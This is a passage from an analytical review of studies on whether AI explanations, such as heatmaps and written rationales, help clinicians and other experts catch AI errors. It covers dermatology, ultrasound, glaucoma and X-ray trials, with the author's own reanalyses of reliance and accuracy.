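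This time, the explanations significantly improved balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). That is less than one extra correctly classified lesion for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was similar in the webcam group (3.2 points) and the device group (2.3 points), though it was not statistically significant in the smaller group.

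The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes settle on one point. Dermatologists made more fixations on lesions when they disagreed with the AI.

| | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of mental effort, which is plausible, since rejecting a prediction usually takes more thought than accepting it. But difficult lesions could also cause both the extra fixations and the disagreement. The table doesn't show whether the effort led to better diagnoses, because a dermatologist who disagreed with the AI may have been catching its error or making one of her own.

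Explanations increased the number of fixations whether or not the dermatologists agreed with the AI. Some of this increase may come from reading the text and looking at the outlines. On chest X-rays, an evidence card made readers check the image more, particularly when the advice was wrong. In the dermatology study, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases when the AI was wrong, apparently in the number of fixations. The explanations may have given the dermatologists more work without directing that work to the AI's errors.

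When readers saw only the prediction, they made slightly more fixations on harder lesions, meaning those on which dermatologists disagreed more (a correlation of 0.14). With explanations, the correlation was 0.13 in both the webcam group and the device group, but 0.01 when the groups were pooled. The near-zero figure may not mean that explanations removed the extra effort, because it probably comes from combining groups whose equipment recorded very different numbers of fixations.

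The 2025 paper doesn't report how often dermatologists accepted wrong predictions, but its other figures allow an estimate. As before, *p* is the share of predictions that are right and *b* the share of wrong ones that readers accept. In a two-choice task, readers who accept right predictions count towards both agreement and accuracy, so these cases cancel out:

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = (1-p)(2b-1)$$

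In the device group, the 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each phase. Without explanations, they agreed with the AI 342 times and were right 336 times. With explanations, they agreed 355 times and were right 345 times. In both phases they agreed with the AI more often than they were right, which is possible only if they accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

With explanations, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 13 more times and gave 9 more right answers, so they must have accepted 11 more right predictions and 2 more wrong ones. If the AI was wrong about 13.5% of these lesions, as it was in its own test, they accepted about 30 of 54 wrong predictions without explanations and 32 with them. A change of two could easily be due to chance. The improvement in this group came entirely from accepting more right predictions, which would also happen if the explanations had only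 made the AI more persuasive.

### Why the two studies differ on accuracy

One study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy and the other didn't, but both could have measured the same modest effect. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and the 1.9-point difference between them has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, calculated from the reported p-values.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gain in the later study might really be larger. Clinicians in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust, which may have distracted them. The later AI was more accurate (86.5% against 81%). The later display showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident, while the earlier display could include several weak explanations.

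Extra agreement with the AI improves accuracy more when the AI is right more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The figures reported in the 2024 study imply that explanations raised acceptance of right predictions by about 1.8 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4.8. Those changes add about 0.6 points to accuracy if the AI is right 81% of the time, and about 0.9 points if it is right 86.5% of the time.

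The simpler display is a more promising explanation, because readers may make better use of a display with less to read. But it could either help or hinder them in catching errors. When a prediction is wrong, the weaker reasons may be the ones that look odd and make a reader suspicious, so showing only the strongest reason could remove a useful warning.

Practice may also have contributed. In both studies, every reader saw the plain predictions first and the explanations later, on the same lesions in the same order. The 2025 paper cites evidence that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but readers can improve at a task without remembering the images. The explanations came in the second round of the 2025 study and the third round of the 2024 study. If people improve most between their first and second attempts, practice would have inflated the 2025 result more. The researchers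 could have separated practice from the effect of the explanations by showing half of the readers the explanations first.

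## Why the same explanation helps some readers and harms others

In the later of the two dermatology studies, explanations raised average accuracy by almost 3 points, yet 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with them. Averages can hide even larger differences between readers. An explanation that added 6 points to the accuracy of half the readers and took 6 points from the other half would appear to make no difference in a trial's average result.

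Counting how many readers improved and how many got worse exaggerates these differences, though. A dermatologist who reads the same 16 lesions twice may well get a different number right the second time, even with the same display. To show that an explanation helps some readers and harms others, researchers need many cases per reader and an estimate of how much each reader's score varies when the display stays the same.

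### Ten readers of the same ultrasound images

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined individual readers. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. In this study, the participants had to judge by eye, a task at which nobody is an expert.

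The readers estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, so its explanations take the form "this looks like a 30-week fetus", with the matching areas highlighted.

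The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The further drop with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6), but that result came from a test for separate groups, although the same readers took part in both stages. A paired test on the individual changes listed in the paper gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day decrease in error to a 1.7-day increase.

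This small average gain combines the results of six readers who improved and four who got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The table shows the five readers for whom the paper individually describes agreement with the model. Agreement means the reader's estimate fell within the model's range.

| Reader | Agreement without, then with, explanations | Change in error with explanations | Comment on the explanations |
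|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49%, then 98% | 7.1 days better | Improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | 29%, then 37% | 7.1 days better | Showed where to look, but sometimes completely off |
| 4 | 100%, then 100% | 1.1 days better | Helped |
| 6 | 100%, then 100% | 0.4 days worse | Not very useful, since proof of accuracy would be enough |
| 8 | 97%, then 69% | 4.4 days worse | Lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions |

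The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so a reader could improve a great deal by copying it. Explanations seem to have led reader 0 to do roughly that, and to have made reader 8 less willing to follow the model, even though it was more accurate than reader 8. This is the opposite of the harm in Siena, where doctors gave up right answers to follow wrong advice. Reader 1's result is harder to explain, because this reader improved as much as reader 0 but still mostly disagreed with the model.

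### What the fixed order leaves uncertain

Random variation between images probably can't account for the largest changes in the third stage, those of readers 0, 1 and 8. If a reader's error on a single image typically changed by 16 days between rounds by chance, the average over 65 images would still change by only about 2 days. But every reader went through the stages in the same order, so any of the third-stage changes could come from practice, fatigue or growing used to the model rather than from the explanation.

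The spread of the readers' scores suggests another possibility. The standard deviation of their average errors shrank from 6.6 days in the second stage to 4.2 in the third, while the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 4.3. These three figures imply a correlation between a reader's error in the second stage and the change that followed:

$$r = \frac{4.2^2 - 6.6^2 - 4.3^2}{2 \times 6.6 \times 4.3} \approx -0.8$$

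Readers who did badly with the model's estimates alone tended to improve the most with explanations, while those who did well tended to improve less or get worse. The explanations may have persuaded readers who had been ignoring a good model to use it. But readers who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next anyway, and those who already match the model have little left to gain. A control group that repeated the second stage without explanations would have shown how much of this catching up happens without them.

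Nicolson and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, clinical experience and opinions of AI predicted who benefits, and found none that did. With only ten readers, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong effect of experience could have gone undetected.

Readers who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have reduced their errors (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). The researchers take this to mean that readers knew when the explanations had helped them. It could also mean that readers who liked the explanations followed the model more closely, which reduced their errors because the model was good. If the model had been worse than the readers, those who liked the explanations might have made larger errors.

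### Reliance when no answer is exactly right

The usual measures of reliance require advice to be either right or wrong, but an estimate in days is almost never exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model with the reader. Let *y* be the true age, *ŷ₁* the reader's unaided estimate, *ŷ₂* the estimate after seeing the model's output, and *ŷₘ* the model's estimate. The reader relied on the model if

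$$|\hat y_2 - \hat y_m| < |\hat y_1 - \hat y_m|$$

and should have relied on it if

$$|\hat y_m - y| < |\hat y_1 - y|$$

A reader relies on the model appropriately if they move towards it when it was closer to the truth than they were, and don't when it was further away. Moving towards a less accurate model is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a more accurate one is under-reliance.

This definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but it can misclassify a good decision. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the reader first estimates 202 and the model estimates 222. If the reader then settles on 210, the final estimate is exactly right, but the definition counts the change as over-reliance because the model's error (12 days) was larger than the reader's (8 days). The researchers point out that they are judging whether the move was justified, and that a justified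 move doesn't always improve the estimate. The reader also made the unaided estimate at least a day earlier, and a reader whose judgement drifts from day to day will sometimes move towards the model without having used it.

By this definition, readers relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images when they saw only its estimates and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.3). In the third stage, they under-relied about twice as often as they over-relied. Agreement with the model also changed little, from 70% to 73%.

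Trust, if anything, declined. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, though neither change was significant. Confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39, which was significant but tiny, and may only reflect that the readers were doing the task for the third time. By the end, the readers were also less comfortable with using such a model in practice (3.50, down from 4.30 at the start). One reader complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes covered the back of the skull and other times the front. Sonographers think in measurements and landmarks, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that an explanation based on visual resemblance didn't fit how they work.

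### Explanations that need a specialist to judge them

Readers can also lack the knowledge that an explanation assumes. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 87 optometrists deciding which patients needed urgent referral for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. According to the abstract, the optometrists were right in 51% of cases on their own and 60% with AI, while the AI alone was right in 80%. The researchers hoped explanations would let the optometrists check the AI's predictions against their own experience of patients, which the AI didn't have.

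In a study of optometrists, explanations didn't improve performance and left the optometrists unsure when to trust the AI. Some explanations were intrinsic, meaning they came from the model's own structure. Others were post-hoc, meaning a separate method, such as Grad-CAM, computed them afterwards. Both kinds moved the optometrists' decisions closer to the AI's recommendations, and post-hoc explanations also made them follow more of the wrong ones.

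Oddly, people moved towards an AI far more accurate than they were but did not become more accurate themselves. If the referral decision had two options and the AI was right 80% of the time, accuracy would stay the same only if the acceptance rate for wrong advice rose four times as much as the rate for right advice. The explanations would then have been most persuasive when the AI was wrong. A less dramatic possibility is that accuracy rose slightly and the study was too small to detect it. The abstract doesn't give separate figures for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

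With the AI's help, the optometrists closed only 9 points of the 29-point gap between their accuracy and the AI's, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Yet explanations made them follow bad advice more often. Someone who can't judge the reasons for a referral can make both mistakes.

### Where heatmaps help and where they don't

Differences between tasks may matter more than differences between readers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on heatmaps and other saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared showing the maps with showing no explanation, 55% found that the maps helped in at least one condition, 30% found that they harmed performance in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many experiments found different effects in different conditions.

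Müller usefully distinguishes tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. In the first kind, people have to predict what a network will do or discover that it relies on something irrelevant. In the second, they have to classify the image themselves, as a clinician does.

| | Task about the AI | Task about the image |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Usually no benefit, sometimes harm | Benefit in some experiments |
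| AI is wrong | Benefit in several experiments | No benefit, sometimes harm |

Heatmaps can therefore help a developer find a network's recurring faults without helping a doctor notice errors when diagnosing a patient. In one medical experiment in the review, heatmaps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present. On normal images, they led physicians to diagnose disease that wasn't there.

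Whether a heatmap helps also depends on the kind of error. Heatmaps helped people understand mistakes that came from the wrong part of an image, such as the background. They didn't help when a network confused two similar species of fox, because the network used the same features whichever species it named. An ECG model that mistakes pericarditis for an infarction makes the same kind of error. Müller concludes that heatmaps help when knowing which part of the image the AI used is enough to know what it detected there.

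Better maps didn't reliably help. Even badly distorted maps usually had little effect on performance, and in one experiment well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Müller's review provides weaker evidence about which readers benefit. At least 62% of the experiments used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject. The only experiment that examined subject expertise compared map designs. More expert radiologists did better with finely detailed maps, and less expert ones did better with ordinary heatmap colours. Müller also excluded graphs and time series, so the review contains no ECG experiments.

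### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same experiment with two kinds of expert. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. In both groups, some people saw only an AI's score and others also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, also used in the melanoma studies, gives equal weight to images with and without a defect or lesion.

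| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved accuracy for both factory workers and radiologists, but the workers caught more of the AI's errors with heatmaps and the radiologists caught fewer. The researchers report a significant difference for the workers (p = 0.007) and no test for the radiologists. They write in their discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers.

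Both figures for wrong predictions depend on very few images. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with two misses and three false alarms in each set. The radiologists' decline amounts to one fewer error caught for every three radiologists, and a different set of five X-rays could have reversed it.

If the contrast is real, the most likely reason is that a circuit board is easier to check than a chest X-ray. The factory's heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker who looks at the marked spot can see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist who looks at a marked shadow on a lung may still not know whether it is a lesion. The radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions both with and without heatmaps, so their gain must have come from the normal X-rays. They correctly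 cleared about 68% of those without heatmaps and 77% with them.

### Three accounts of expertise

Researchers offer three main accounts of how a reader's expertise changes the effect of an explanation. Their predictions conflict when the AI's advice is wrong.

| Account | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations teach novices where to look | Novices correct more of their own mistakes | Novices catch more errors, provided the marked place shows the error |
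| Novices can't tell a bad explanation from a good one | Novices accept more advice | Novices catch fewer errors, and experts are less affected |
| Experts already know what the explanation shows | Experts barely change | Experts catch as many errors as before |

The non-radiologists who gained from arrows on chest X-rays fit the first account, but all the advice they received was correct. Müller's review offers better support from teaching experiments, in which people who learned to tell similar categories apart using heatmaps did better in a later test. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people worse at the task even after the AI was removed. No medical experiment has yet shown novices catching clearly more wrong predictions because an explanation taught them where to look.

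The second account better explains the effects of wrong advice. The same paper describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy at identifying birds, particularly among non-experts. The account also fits the results for the optometrists and for the doctors in Siena who rated wrong explanations about as highly as correct ones. But the optometry study had no specialists for comparison, and the reported loss of right answers in Siena combines novices and experts, so neither shows whether expertise protects readers.

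The third account fits the Siena specialists, whose accuracy rose by only 1 point with written explanations, and the radiologists in the arrow experiment. Senoner and colleagues' results contradict it. Their radiologists had an average of 13.5 years of experience, and those who saw heatmaps were still more accurate than those who saw only the AI's score. Factory workers gained 7.7 points of balanced accuracy, while untrained people recruited online gained 6.3 on the same boards. The margin of error on that 1.4-point difference is more than 5 points, so it doesn't show that experts gain either less or more.

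Experts often reject good advice, so they may gain more from explanations than the third account implies. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw only the score overruled 28% of the AI's correct predictions, while those who saw heatmaps overruled 18%. An explanation that leads experts to accept more correct advice may also lead them to accept some wrong advice, which would explain why the group with heatmaps seemed to catch fewer errors.

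### Knowing half of the answer

Job titles and years of experience are crude measures of whether someone can judge a particular explanation. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) notes that experts are no more accurate than novices outside their own field. Even within a field, a doctor may know one sign well and another hardly at all.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations from language models, without medical images, and grouped people by how well they knew each question. People who knew the answer immediately judged the AI's answer best when they saw no explanation. Those who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with explanations. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time were the most likely to accept a wrong answer, because a short explanation convinced them.

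None of the three accounts predicts this pattern, because each implies that the effect rises or falls steadily with knowledge. But the pattern would be plausible for ECGs. Suppose a model reports an infarction in the man with pericarditis and cites ST elevation. A cardiologist counts the leads that show it and rejects the diagnosis. A junior doctor knows that ST elevation can mean an infarction, finds it where the explanation indicates, and accepts the diagnosis because she doesn't know what else should be there. The explanation can't mislead a student out of a correct diagnosis if he couldn't have read the tracing without it.

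Familiarity with AI may matter separately from medical knowledge. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI disagree. When the AI was wrong, written explanations misled 73.3% of those with no experience of AI into switching, compared with 36.9% of those with some. But bar charts misled 59.0% of the experienced group, more than any other format did. A cardiologist who has never used an AI system could therefore be skilled at reading the tracing but inexperienced at interpreting the explanation.

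Researchers could separate these possibilities on ECGs by first testing whether each doctor can interpret the signs that the explanations will cite, then comparing error detection with and without explanations at each level of knowledge. Years since qualification would be a poor substitute for this test. The doctors who most need protection may be those who can interpret ST elevation but not reciprocal changes.
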